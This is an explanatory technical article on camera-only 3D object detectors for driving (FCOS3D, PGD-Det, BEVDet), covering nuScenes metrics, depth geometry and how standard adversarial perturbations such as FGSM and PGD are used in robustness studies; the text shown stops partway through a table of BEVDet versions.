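# Camera-only 3D object detectors and their sensitivity to input perturbations: FCOS3D, BEVDet, DETR3D and PETR

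## Finding objects in 3D from camera images, and measuring small disturbances

Camera-only 3D object detectors identify the objects around a vehicle from ordinary colour images and estimate each one's position, size and motion. They don't use lidar, which measures distance directly with a laser, so they are cheaper to install but must infer distance from appearance. Four designs from 2021 and 2022 cover the main approaches. FCOS3D processes each image separately. BEVDet projects image features onto a map of the ground. DETR3D and PETR use attention, the core operation in transformer neural networks. All four lose accuracy when their input images are altered too slightly for a person to notice. Only a few studies have compared how much accuracy each one loses, and they share a dataset, two scores and a small set of attacks.

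### The task on nuScenes

The dataset is *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which contains 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each, selected from recordings made in Boston and Singapore by cars with six cameras, five radars and one lidar. Each camera delivers images of 1600 × 900 pixels. The front and side cameras each cover 70 degrees and point 55 degrees apart, so neighbouring views overlap by about 15 degrees, and an object in the overlap appears in both images. The rear camera covers 110 degrees. Annotators placed 3D boxes around objects in two frames per second, with an average of 20 vehicles and 7 pedestrians per frame. The scenes are split into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. *OmniScene* (2025), a paper on combining several sensors, still describes nuScenes as a standard benchmark.

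For every set of six images, a detector must return a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. The ten classes are car, truck, bus, trailer, construction vehicle, pedestrian, motorcycle, bicycle, traffic cone and barrier. *DETR3D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents a box as nine numbers: three for the position of its centre, three for its size, one for its heading and two for its velocity over the ground. The benchmark also requires an attribute, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing.

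### Why a pixel gives a direction but no distance

The usual model of a camera is the pinhole. Take a point that lies X metres to the right of the camera, Y metres below it and Z metres in front of it. Its image falls at the pixel

$$u = f\,\frac{X}{Z} + c_x, \qquad v = f\,\frac{Y}{Z} + c_y$$

where f is the focal length in pixels and (c_x, c_y) is the pixel straight ahead of the lens. These constants are the camera's intrinsic parameters. Its extrinsic parameters describe where it sits on the car and which way it points. The supplement to *nuScenes* (2020) explains that the team measured both kinds with calibration targets and updated them about twice a week, and the detectors receive them as known inputs.

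Suppose a made-up camera has f = 1,000 and its centre at (800, 450), and a pedestrian stands at X = 3, Y = 1, Z = 20. Then u = 800 + 1,000 × 3/20 = 950 and v = 450 + 1,000 × 1/20 = 500. A point at (6, 2, 40) lands on exactly the same pixel, and so does one at (1.5, 0.5, 10). Division by Z has thrown the distance away. To go back from the image to the world one has to supply a depth d:

$$X = (u - c_x)\,\frac{d}{f}, \qquad Y = (v - c_y)\,\frac{d}{f}, \qquad Z = d$$

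Huang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BEVDet*, write the same step in matrix form, multiplying the pixel by its depth d and then applying the inverse of the intrinsic matrix. Every value of d gives a valid 3D point, and together these points form a ray out of the camera. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *FCOS3D*, call the problem ill-posed because the image lacks the depth that the output requires.

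The two kinds of error differ greatly in size. If the detector in the example misplaces the pedestrian by one pixel sideways, the position shifts by 20/1,000 of a metre, or 2 centimetres. If it estimates the depth as 22 metres instead of the true 20, the position moves to X = 3.3, Z = 22, an error of 2.02 metres on the ground. A detector has to learn depth from cues in the image, such as the apparent size of a car or the height at which its wheels meet the road, and anything that disturbs those cues can move a box along its ray.

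### Convolution, attention and the backbone

Every detector discussed here begins with a backbone, a network that turns each camera image into a coarser grid of feature vectors. At one sixteenth of the input resolution, for instance, each vector summarises the image content in and around a patch of 16 × 16 pixels.

Most of these backbones are convolutional. A convolution slides a small window of weights over its input and, at each position, computes a weighted sum of the values under the window. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every position and every image. One layer combines only nearby values, but a deep stack of layers lets distant parts of the image influence one another. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, which are common in this literature, have 50 and 101 layers.

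Attention also computes a weighted sum, but it works out the weights afresh for each input. A query vector, which stands for whatever is looking for information, meets a set of candidate locations. Each candidate j has a value vector v_j and receives a score s_j according to how well it matches the query. The output is

$$\sum_j a_j v_j, \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

so the weights a_j are positive and add up to 1. With two candidates that score 2 and 0, the weights come to 0.88 and 0.12. The candidates may lie anywhere, in any of the six images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *BEVFormer*, use a cheaper variant in which each query reads only a few sampled points, with weights that again add up to 1. A changed pixel can therefore act on attention in two ways, through the values that enter the sum and through the weights that decide how much each value counts. This does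 not by itself make attention more fragile, since a query can also give a corrupted location a low weight.

In image classification papers, "transformer" normally means that attention has replaced convolution in the backbone, but in camera-only 3D detectors it usually refers to a later stage. That stage is either the lifting step, which carries image features into 3D space or attaches 3D positions to them, or the decoding step, which turns features into boxes. DETR3D is a transformer-based detector in this later-stage sense, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues extract its image features with an ordinary ResNet-101, as in FCOS3D. BEVFormer's example backbone is also a ResNet-101.

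BEVDet's "view transformer" module uses no attention; the name means only that it transforms one view into another. However, Huang and colleagues built the Tiny and Base versions of BEVDet on Swin Transformer, a backbone that does use attention, while their R50 and R101 versions are entirely convolutional. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *PETR*, also tried ResNet, Swin and VoVNetV2, another convolutional network. Because the backbone can be swapped, a result for PETR or BEVDet is hard to interpret without knowing which one was used.

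Apart from the backbone, the designs differ in whether they use attention after it, whether they build a bird's-eye-view (BEV) grid (an explicit map of features over the ground plane, seen from above), and whether they estimate depth as a separate quantity. In the table, an object query is a learned vector that gathers image evidence for one possible object, and the detector predicts one box from it.

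| Detector | Attention after the backbone | BEV grid | Explicit depth estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS3D | None | No | Yes, one value at each image location |
| BEVDet | None | Yes | Yes, probabilities over a range of depths at each image location |
| DETR3D | Between object queries | No | No |
| PETR | From object queries to image features | No | No, each image location carries a series of candidate depths |
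| BEVFormer | From grid cells to image features, and again when decoding boxes | Yes | No |

The two main robustness studies classify detectors differently. *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) counts DETR3D as a transformer without BEV features, as in the table. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) classifies both DETR3D and PETR as BEV, because it uses the label for every detector that processes all the camera images jointly. A finding about "BEV models" can therefore include DETR3D in one paper but not in the other.

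### Two scores: mAP and NDS

Mean average precision (mAP) measures whether a detector finds the right objects in roughly the right places. Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real object, and recall is the share of real objects that some prediction matches. Accepting lower-confidence boxes raises recall and usually lowers precision, so varying the confidence threshold traces out a curve. Average precision (AP) is the normalised area under that curve, which nuScenes restricts to the region where precision and recall both exceed 10%. If a detector never reaches that region for a class, its AP for that class is zero.

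A match on nuScenes depends on the distance between the predicted and the true centre on the ground. Older benchmarks used the overlap between the two boxes instead. Caesar and colleagues gave that up because a pedestrian or a bicycle covers so little ground that even a small error in position leaves no overlap, which would put most camera-based methods at zero on those classes. They set four distance thresholds, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres, and average over these and over the classes:

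$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D}\text{AP}_{c,d}, \qquad D = \{0.5, 1, 2, 4\}$$

With ten classes and four distance thresholds, mAP is the mean of forty AP values. The supplement lists the AP on cars for PointPillars, a lidar detector, as 53.0 at half a metre, 69.6 at one metre, 74.1 at two and 76.9 at four, with a mean of 68.4. The pedestrian in the pinhole example, misplaced by 2.02 metres, would be a miss at the first three thresholds and a hit at the last. Since all classes have equal weight, a drop in AP on bicycles lowers mAP as much as an equal drop on cars, though there are far more cars.

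The nuScenes Detection Score, or NDS, adds the quality of the boxes. It takes in five error terms, each of them a mean over classes, all for predictions within 2 metres of a true object:

- translation, the distance between centres on the ground, in metres
- scale, 1 minus the overlap of the two boxes once centre and heading are aligned
- orientation, the difference in heading, in radians
- velocity, in metres per second
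- attribute, 1 minus the share of correct attributes.

Velocity and attribute errors leave out cones and barriers, and the orientation error leaves out cones, for which a heading makes no sense. The score itself is

$$\text{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\Big[5\,\text{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\big(1 - \min(1, \text{err}_i)\big)\Big]$$

Both mAP and NDS enter this formula as fractions and appear below as percentage points.

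A disturbance that halves a detector's mAP can lower its NDS by only about a fifth. For example, a hypothetical detector might have an mAP of 30% and errors of 0.70 for translation, 0.27 for scale, 0.50 for orientation, 1.30 for velocity and 0.20 for attributes. The error terms contribute 0.30, 0.73, 0.50, 0 and 0.80, which add up to 2.33, so the NDS is (5 × 0.30 + 2.33)/10, or 38.3%. If a disturbance halves the mAP to 15% and leaves the errors on the remaining matches unchanged, the NDS falls to (5 × 0.15 + 2.33)/10, or 30.8%.

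This happens because the error terms leave out missed objects and cover only the boxes that still match, which may well be the easy ones that are large, close and unobstructed. A disturbed detector can therefore, in principle, have a lower translation error than an undisturbed one. As a safeguard, Caesar and colleagues set all the errors for a class to 1 if its recall does not reach 10%. In the made-up case, if this happened to one class out of ten and the other nine stayed at 0.27, the mean scale error would rise from 0.27 to about 0.34, taking 0.7 points off NDS. If every class fell below 10% recall at all four distances, NDS would be zero.

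The error terms can keep NDS well above mAP even when a detector finds almost nothing. Under one strong attack by Xie and colleagues, PETR's mAP fell to 0.9 out of 100, but its NDS was still 8.8, with 8.3 of those points coming from the scale, orientation and attribute terms.

The DETR3D paper lists a velocity error of 1.40 metres per second for a plain FCOS3D on the validation set, and 0.84 for a DETR3D that started from FCOS3D's trained weights. Because the error is capped at 1, FCOS3D already earns nothing for velocity and an attack cannot lower that part of its score, whereas DETR3D has 1.6 points of NDS to lose. The substitute value of 1 can even make a detector's error look smaller. MonoDIS, an early camera-only method, had a velocity error of 2.86 on buses, so a disturbance that made it miss nearly all the buses would have lowered its mean velocity error. For these reasons, mAP is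 the safer guide to how many objects a disturbance makes a detector lose, and NDS is more useful when mAP is available alongside it.

### Perturbations, budgets and attacks

A digital image is a list of numbers between 0 and 255, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Six nuScenes images at full resolution amount to about 26 million such numbers. Write them as x, and write the change that someone makes to them as r. The most common restriction on r is a perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single value:

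$$\max_k |r_k| \le \epsilon$$

Researchers call this an L∞ bound. Zhu and colleagues use budgets of up to 8, which is about 3% of the full range. In papers that rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1, such as the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the same budget would be 0.031. The bound limits the size of each change but not the number of values changed, so all 26 million may change.

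An attacker looks for a harmful r by trying to increase the loss L, a number that measures how much the detector's output disagrees with the true boxes. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters on fixed images, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. The gradient of L with respect to x gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value increases the loss, and the training software can compute it in one backward pass.

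The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in that direction. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

where y stands for the correct answer. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each value moves by the full budget, up or down, however weak its gradient (a gradient of exactly zero leaves it in place). Take three pixel values of 120, 250 and 3, with gradients of 0.02, 0.5 and −0.001 and a budget of 8. The step produces 128, 258 and −5. The last two are not valid pixels, and clipping, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes as the normal remedy, brings them back to 255 and 0.

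Goodfellow et al. attributed the method's success to the near-linear behaviour of neural networks. Suppose the loss were exactly linear, with a slope of size g for each of n pixel values. FGSM changes every value in the direction that increases the loss, raising it by εgn. With random noise of the same strength, plus or minus ε with equal chance, most of the contributions cancel, and the loss typically shifts by only εg√n. The ratio between the two is √n, or about 5,000 for 26 million values. Real detectors are not linear, and their slopes vary from pixel to pixel, so the figure is only an illustration, but it shows how a network can tolerate visible random noise and still fail on a perturbation too small for people to see.

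One large step can also overshoot, because the gradient is accurate only near the original image and the loss may be falling again at a distance of ε. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than optimal, and that many smaller steps work better. Zhu and colleagues saw this problem in 3D detectors, some of which scored slightly higher again as the FGSM budget grew to 4 and 8.

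Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes the smaller steps. In the notation of Xie and colleagues, the update is

$$r_{i+1} = \text{Proj}_\epsilon\big(r_i + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla L)\big)$$

In PGD, the attacker starts from a small random perturbation, computes the gradient at the current image, moves every value by the step size α, and then projects. For an L∞ bound, projection means cutting any change larger than ε back to ε. With ε = 8 and α = 2, for example, a change that grows from 7 to 9 is cut back to 8. The attacker then computes a new gradient and repeats the process. Madry and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat PGD as a practical way to maximise the loss within the budget, and they train networks on the images it produces to make the networks more resistant. PGD also stands for Probabilistic and Geometric Depth, a detector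 that Xie and colleagues write as PGD-Det to avoid confusion.

The strength of a PGD attack depends on the number and size of its steps as well as its budget, ε. Xie and colleagues set ε to 5 and the step size α to 0.1, so ten steps can change a pixel value by at most 1, and a change of 5 takes all fifty of their steps. Zhu and colleagues always take ten steps and vary ε. This difference alone makes scores from the two papers at the same ε incomparable, and their losses also differ. Zhu and colleagues raise the detector's whole training loss, while Xie and colleagues attack either the class labels or the position, heading and velocity of the boxes.

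FGSM and PGD require white-box access, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and commonly builds the perturbation on a different model in the hope that it also works on the target. Xie and colleagues test this by optimising printed-looking patches on one detector and pasting them into the images of another. White-box results are more useful for looking for a detector's weakest point than for predicting what a criminal might do to a car, since altering camera images in real time is hard, as Xie and colleagues concede.

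The weakest point and the typical case are different quantities. If S is a detector's score on disturbed images, worst-case robustness within a budget is

$$\min_{\max_k|r_k| \le \epsilon} S(x + r)$$

and average-case robustness is the mean of S over disturbances that come from some source without regard to the model, such as sensor noise, motion blur or fog. Zhu and colleagues call the two adversarial and natural robustness, and a good result on one does not carry over to the other. The average is fairly easy to estimate: apply the corruption to the validation set and compute mAP. No one can compute the minimum for a network of this size. An attack finds one harmful r, and a better attack might find a worse one, so a score under PGD is only an upper limit on the true worst case. When one detector holds up better than another under PGD, it may be sturdier, or it may merely have gradients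 that are harder to follow.

Detectors can be compared by the score they keep under attack or by the share of their original score that they lose, and the two measures can rank them differently. Suppose one detector's NDS drops from 48 to 20 and another's from 38 to 18. The first still scores higher under attack, but it has lost 58% of its original score, against 53% for the second. A driver would care about the remaining score, while someone studying how a design affects sensitivity would look at the relative loss. The choice matters for these detectors because their starting scores differ so much. Among the camera-only models that Zhu and colleagues tested, NDS on undisturbed validation images ranges from 37.2 for BEVDet to 47.9 for BEVFormer.

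## FCOS3D: convolutional prediction in each image

FCOS3D, the earliest of the four detectors, detects objects in each camera image separately, then merges the resulting boxes across cameras. Wang and colleagues adapted it from FCOS, a 2D detector in which every location on a feature map predicts its distance to the four sides of the box around it. A 3D box has six faces, and their distances are hard to learn from an image. FCOS3D therefore predicts the image position and depth of the object's centre, along with the size and heading of the box.

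### Five feature maps and their training targets

The backbone is a ResNet-101 with deformable convolutions, which compute their sampling positions from the input. Adding them raised mAP on the nuScenes validation set from 28.0 to 29.5 and NDS from 34.9 to 37.2.

A feature pyramid then turns the backbone's output into five maps, P3 to P7. P3 has one location for every 8 × 8 pixels, and each later map has half the resolution of the one before, so P7 has one location for every 128 × 128 pixels. A full-size nuScenes image gives about 30,000 locations across the five maps, and the detector can predict a box at each one. The same prediction layers, called the head, process all five maps, with only a few learned scale factors specific to each level.

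Training requires a rule for assigning objects to locations. Wang and colleagues draw the smallest upright rectangle around the projected 3D box and measure the distance from each location inside it to the farthest side. Distances up to 48 pixels go to P3, 48 to 96 to P4, 96 to 192 to P5, 192 to 384 to P6, and anything larger to P7. For a car 60 pixels wide, the farthest side is 30 pixels from the centre, so the car is assigned to P3. When the same car is close enough to span 300 pixels, the distance is 150 and it is assigned to P5. The rectangle is used only to select the level, and the detector does not predict it.

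Within a level, a location counts as a positive example only if it lies within 1.5 times the spacing between locations of the object's projected 3D centre, or 12 pixels on P3. A location that qualifies for two objects is assigned to the one whose centre is nearer. FCOS instead uses the object with the smaller box, which gave large objects such as trailers too little weight in training.

### Outputs and losses

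The head makes the following predictions at every location. The weights are those in the training loss.

| Output | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | Focal loss | 1 |
| Attribute, such as parked or moving | Softmax classification loss | 1 |
| Offset from the location to the projected centre (Δx, Δy) | Smooth L1 | 1 |
| Depth (d) | Smooth L1 | 0.2, then 1 in fine-tuning |
| Width, length and height | Smooth L1 | 1 |
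| Heading angle (θ), which repeats every 180 degrees | Smooth L1 | 1 |
| Direction class, which tells front from back | Softmax classification loss | 1 |
| Velocity over the ground | Smooth L1 | 0.05 |
| Centre-ness | Binary cross-entropy | 1 |

Smooth L1 grows with the square of a small error and in proportion to a large one, so a few very wrong boxes don't dominate training. The focal loss deals with a different imbalance, since nearly all of the 30,000 locations show background. With p as the probability that the network gives to the correct answer, it is

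$$L_{\text{cls}} = -0.25\,(1-p)^2 \log p$$

At p = 0.9 the squared factor is 0.01 and at p = 0.1 it is 0.81, which means that easy locations contribute almost nothing. The total adds the weighted terms and divides by the number of positive locations:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{pos}}}\big(L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{attr}} + L_{\text{loc}} + L_{\text{dir}} + L_{\text{ct}}\big)$$

Here L_loc collects all the smooth L1 terms, and the other subscripts stand for class, attribute, direction and centre-ness.

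Centre-ness expresses how close a location is to the object's projected centre. Its training target is

$$c = e^{-2.5\,(\Delta x^2 + \Delta y^2)}$$

which equals 1 at the centre and falls off smoothly around it. At test time FCOS3D multiplies the class score by the predicted centre-ness to get the confidence of a box.

Predicting depth needed the most care. The head outputs a number, and the depth is an exponential of it, which keeps the depth positive. In an early version, computing the loss on the depth in metres instead of on the exponent raised mAP from 22.7 to 25.0. Raising the weight of the depth loss from 0.2 to 1 at the end of training added 2.1 points, bringing the single-model result to 31.6 mAP and 39.3 NDS. The better-known validation figures of 34.3 mAP and 41.5 NDS also rely on longer training, combining several models, and averaging over each image and its mirror image. FCOS3D's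 starting score in a robustness study therefore depends on which version the study uses.

### How a depth error becomes a missed object

To place a box in 3D, FCOS3D adds the predicted offset to the location's pixel position and inserts the predicted depth into the back-projection equations given earlier. This lifting step acts on individual boxes and uses no 3D feature map.

Take a camera with a focal length of 1,266 pixels and an object whose centre lies 300 pixels to the right of the image centre. At the true depth of 40 metres, its sideways position is 300 × 40/1,266 = 9.48 metres. If the network estimates 44 metres, the box moves to 10.43 metres sideways and 44 metres ahead. The error on the ground is

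$$\sqrt{0.95^2 + 4^2} \approx 4.1 \text{ metres}$$

so the box misses even the loosest nuScenes threshold of 4 metres. The object counts as missed, and the displaced box counts as a false detection. Its confidence may not change at all, because neither the class score nor the centre-ness measures whether the depth is right.

The tolerance shrinks with distance. For an object at the same 300-pixel offset, these are the largest depth errors that still give a match:

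| True depth | 0.5 m threshold | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 4.9% | 9.7% | 19.5% | 38.9% |
| 20 m | 2.4% | 4.9% | 9.7% | 19.5% |
| 40 m | 1.2% | 2.4% | 4.9% | 9.7% |

A 10% depth error corresponds to a small difference in the image. With this camera, a person 1.7 metres tall appears 54 pixels high at 40 metres and 49 pixels high at 44. The exponential makes distant objects even harder to locate, because a given shift in the exponent changes the depth by the same percentage at every distance. A shift of 0.095 adds 10%, which is 1 metre for an object 10 metres away and 4 metres for one at 40.

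In *Probabilistic and Geometric Depth*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2021) tested how much depth errors limit the detector by replacing its raw outputs with the true values. Depth was the only output whose replacement alone brought a considerable gain, both on nuScenes and on the older KITTI driving dataset. When they corrected everything except depth, the results stayed close to the original. Correcting both depth and class gave nearly ideal scores.

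The same team measured a mean relative depth error of 4.27% for FCOS3D on KITTI, counting only predictions that matched a real object. At 40 metres that would be 1.7 metres, close to the 2-metre threshold. A small disturbance may therefore be enough to push many boxes over a threshold by adding to an existing error. The experiment with true values can't confirm this, because it shows where ordinary errors reduce accuracy, not which output an attacker can change most easily. An attack could just as well lower the class scores.

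### Which pixels can affect a box

Each prediction depends on the pixels in its receptive field, the area of the image that feeds into its location through the successive layers. FCOS-style heads use 3 × 3 convolutions, so four layers extend this area by four locations in every direction, or 32 pixels on P3 and 512 on P7. The backbone has already combined information from a wide area, and the pyramid passes information from its coarse maps to its fine ones. A pixel well outside an object can therefore change the object's predicted box. Deformable convolutions also make the receptive field depend on the image.

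In practice, nearby pixels usually influence a prediction far more than those at the edge of the receptive field. Wang and colleagues suspected that FCOS3D's effective field was too small for large objects, whose size and heading it often got wrong. A small effective field might also limit how far a local disturbance spreads, but it would leave the detector with less surrounding evidence to compensate for the disturbance. Both effects are hypotheses, and the architecture doesn't show which is larger.

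FCOS3D applies the same weights to all six camera images but processes each image separately. Batch normalisation, which rescales features inside the network, doesn't mix information between images either, because at test time it uses constants stored during training. If mud covers the front camera, the boxes the network computes from the left camera's image don't change.

Only the final merge can change that. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.datasets.nuscenes_mono_dataset*, part of the software library on which FCOS3D runs, shows the procedure:

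1. Move each camera's boxes into coordinates centred on the car, and discard any that lie beyond the benchmark's range for their class.
2. Convert the boxes from all six cameras to a common frame.
3. Apply non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes others of the same class that overlap it by more than a set amount, here 5% as seen from above.

A disturbed camera can therefore remove a neighbouring camera's correct box by producing a more confident wrong box that overlaps it. This can happen mainly in the narrow zones that two cameras share, because each box lies along a ray from its own camera. In these zones, the undisturbed camera may also supply a good box that the disturbed one has lost. But if the disturbed camera puts a second box for a 4.5-metre car more than about 4.1 metres from the first along the car's length, the overlap falls below 5% and both boxes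 survive, one as a false detection.

Merging detections from the six views has little effect on ordinary accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' ablation (a series of tests that adds components one at a time), suppression across the views raised mAP by 0.3 points, from 25.7 to 26.0. Suppression only chooses between finished boxes, so it can't combine two partial views of a truck that straddles an image border.

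This isolation should help when dirt or a patch affects a single camera, but not when pixel noise perturbs each of the six images. FCOS3D's training may also be a weakness here, because the only augmentation was mirror-image flips, with no artificial blur or noise.

### PGD-Det: a second and third estimate of depth

PGD-Det keeps most of FCOS3D but estimates depth differently. It also trains its 3D boxes to agree with the 2D boxes it predicts for the same objects. OpenMMLab's *Source code for mmdet3d.models.dense_heads.pgd_head* defines PGD-Det's head as an extension of FCOS3D's, and Xie and colleagues group both detectors as monocular.

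PGD-Det adds a depth branch that places points 10 metres apart along the depth range and assigns a probability to each. The branch's estimate is the probability-weighted average, so probabilities of 0.3 at 30 metres, 0.6 at 40 and 0.1 at 50 would give 38 metres. A learned weight combines this with FCOS3D's direct estimate, which ended up contributing about a quarter of the result. PGD-Det then multiplies the box's confidence by a depth score, which is the mean of the two highest probabilities (0.45 in the example). A box with uncertain depth therefore ranks lower than it would in FCOS3D.

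Another estimate comes from the other objects in the image. If two objects stand on the same flat ground, their depths d₁ and d₂ satisfy approximately

$$d_2 \approx \frac{v_1}{v_2}\,d_1 + \frac{f}{2v_2}\,(h_1 - h_2)$$

where v is the number of pixels between an object's centre and the horizon, h is its real height and f is the focal length. Two equally tall cars with centres 60 and 30 pixels below the horizon must differ in depth by a factor of two, so if the first is 20 metres away, the second is at 40. PGD-Det forms such an estimate from up to five other objects. It gives most weight to those that are close by in the image, similar in class and confident about their own depth. A further weight, which varies by location, blends the result with the object's own estimate.

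Depth estimates that assume flat ground are sensitive to small height errors at long range. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for an object 50 pixels below the horizon, a height mismatch of 10 centimetres can shift the estimated depth by about 1.5 metres. In one image with eight cars, they took the depths of the nearest two as known and derived the rest. The estimate for the third car was 16.78 metres, against a true depth of 16.50, but the estimate for the farthest was 36.51 metres, against a true depth of 42.85.

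On nuScenes, the probabilistic branch added 1.4 points of mAP and the propagation between objects added another 0.9, bringing it to 34.8. On the test set, PGD-Det reached 38.6 mAP and 44.8 NDS, against 35.8 and 42.8 for FCOS3D. *PersDet* (2022), on a later camera-only detector, says PGD-Det considerably reduces the depth problem but adds computation and delay. Wang and colleagues maintain that most of their modules add no computation at test time, and report 36 images per second on KITTI.

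Combining several estimates might dampen an error that affects only one of them. But propagation also creates a path that FCOS3D lacks, through which a disturbance that changes one car's depth can shift its neighbours' depths. Wang and colleagues block gradients through the propagation step during training, so an attacker who kept that block would get no gradient through this path and could underestimate its effect.

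### FCOS3D as a starting point for later detectors

FCOS3D is now used mainly to pre-train backbones. A network that has learned to estimate size and depth from single images already has useful features, so researchers keep its backbone, discard the head and train a different detector on top. DETR3D did this in 2021, and the main experiments in *DQ3D* (2025) use a VoVNet-99 backbone pre-trained with FCOS3D on nuScenes, inside a detector based on StreamPETR, a successor to PETR.

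FCOS3D pre-training is a form of perspective pre-training, which affects scores enough that *FreqPDE* (2025) and *CAM3DNet* (2026) both mark the methods in their results tables that benefited from it. FCOS3D pre-training isn't universal. FreqPDE's own ResNet-50 starts from weights pre-trained on nuImages, a related set of labelled driving images, and *Foundation4D* (2026) starts from a detector trained on internal data without nuScenes. Transformer-based detectors may therefore differ in their backbones' pre-training, which could itself affect robustness.

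OpenMMLab's *Vision-Based 3D Detection*, a guide to its software, still uses the original FCOS3D as its worked example. Later detectors with similar names can be confused with each other. Wang and colleagues also call PGD-Det FCOS3D++, whereas *MV-FCOS3D++* (2022) describes a multi-camera detector that, unlike FCOS3D, combines the camera views in a 3D grid of cells.

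## BEVDet: spreading image features over a ground grid by predicted depth

FCOS3D estimates a single depth for each box and uses it to place the box in 3D. BEVDet moves the image features into 3D first, then looks for objects on a map of the ground that all six cameras share. Philion and Fidler (2020), in *Lift, Splat, Shoot*, introduced this lifting step for a model that marks vehicles, lanes and drivable road on a map seen from above. ("Shoot" refers to planning the car's path, which BEVDet leaves out.)

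### Lifting and splatting

At each feature location, the network outputs a feature vector **c** and a list of probabilities α_d, one for each of a fixed set of depths. The probabilities add up to 1. Lifting places a copy of the feature vector at every depth and scales it by that depth's probability:

$$\mathbf{c}_d = \alpha_d\,\mathbf{c}$$

Together, the weighted copies at all depths form the outer product of α and **c**, a table with one row per depth and one column per feature channel. The back-projection equations then give each copy a 3D position, so a single feature location becomes a series of weighted points along its ray. This placement has no learned parameters and depends only on the camera's calibration.

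Splatting divides the ground into square cells, ignores height, and adds up everything that lands in the same cell:

$$\mathbf{b}(g) = \sum_{(k,p,d)\,\in\,g} \alpha_{k,p,d}\,\mathbf{c}_{k,p}$$

The sum for cell g runs over every combination of camera k, feature location p and depth d whose point falls inside the cell. The sums for all cells form the BEV grid.

If the network gives one depth a probability of 1, the whole feature goes into one cell. If all depths are equally probable, the same weak feature appears all along the ray. Philion and Fidler wanted the network to be able to do either, depending on how clear the image is. They trained it without depth measurements, so the probabilities improve only to the extent that better placement improves the final map. Their depths ran from 4 to 45 metres in 1-metre steps, and their grid had 200 × 200 cells, each half a metre wide.

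### How a pixel change reaches the grid

In a simple example, one feature channel has a value of 2 and there are only three depths, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A disturbance swaps the first two probabilities but leaves the feature value unchanged.

| | Near cell | Middle cell | Far cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Original contribution to the grid | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
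| Probabilities after the swap | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Contribution after the swap | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The total is still 2, but most of it has moved to the middle cell. If the two depths were 20 and 21 metres and the final box followed the strongest cell, the box would shift by about a metre, enough to miss the tightest nuScenes threshold. If they were 20 and 30 metres, it would miss all four.

A pixel change can also act on the feature value. If the value drops from 2 to 1 and the probabilities stay the same, the cells receive 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The evidence is weaker but still in the right place. When both factors change, the change in a cell is

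$$\Delta(\alpha_d c) = \alpha_d\,\Delta c + c\,\Delta\alpha_d + \Delta\alpha_d\,\Delta c$$

where α_dΔc comes from the feature value and cΔα_d from the depth weight. The last term is negligible if both changes are small. A change in the feature value scales a channel's contribution by the same factor all along the ray. A change in the depth weights moves it along the ray and preserves the total, unless some of it leaves the grid. BEVDet computes both factors from the same backbone features, so most disturbances probably affect both at once.

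Depth weights change gradually, which offers some protection. To swap weights of 0.7 and 0.2, a disturbance has to change the difference between the two underlying scores by 2.5. Swapping 0.45 and 0.43 takes a change of only 0.09, but this has little effect because, for a feature value of 2, the contributions go from 0.90 and 0.86 to 0.86 and 0.90. A detector that kept only the most probable depth would move the whole feature in either case. But a smooth function also gives a white-box attacker a usable gradient. Philion and Fidler made every step differentiable so that errors on the map could train the image network, and the same gradient can continue through the depth weights and image features to the pixels.

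BEVDet combines the cameras' features before predicting boxes, whereas FCOS3D keeps the cameras separate until the boxes are finished. Convolutions on BEVDet's grid mix neighbouring cells regardless of which camera filled them, so mud on one camera can affect what the detector finds in another's view. This mixing can also help when a camera is missing. When Philion and Fidler removed the front camera, their model extended the road and lanes into the gap and filled in the body of a car when only a corner of it was visible in another view. Randomly dropping one camera from each training sample made the model cope better with missing cameras, and also gave the best result when all six were working. Huang and colleagues don't list this step in BEVDet's training. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the grid's redundant features give an attack more to corrupt.

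### BEVDet's four modules

Huang and colleagues built BEVDet almost entirely from existing parts:

1. The image-view encoder consists of a backbone and a small network that merges features of different resolutions.
2. The view transformer performs the lifting and splatting described above.
3. The BEV encoder, a convolutional network with ResNet blocks, processes the grid much as a backbone processes an image.
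4. The detection head predicts boxes from the grid. It is the first stage of the head from CenterPoint, a lidar detector.

The four published versions differ mainly in backbone and resolution. These are their scores on the nuScenes validation set:

| Version | Backbone | Input image | Cell width | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet-R50 | ResNet-50 | 704 × 256 | 0.8 m | 29.8 | 37.9 |
| BEVDet-R101 | ResNet-101 | 704 × 256 | 0.8 m | 30.2 | 38.1 |
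| BEVDet-Tiny | Swin-Tiny | 704 × 256 | 0.8 m | 31.2 | 39.2 |
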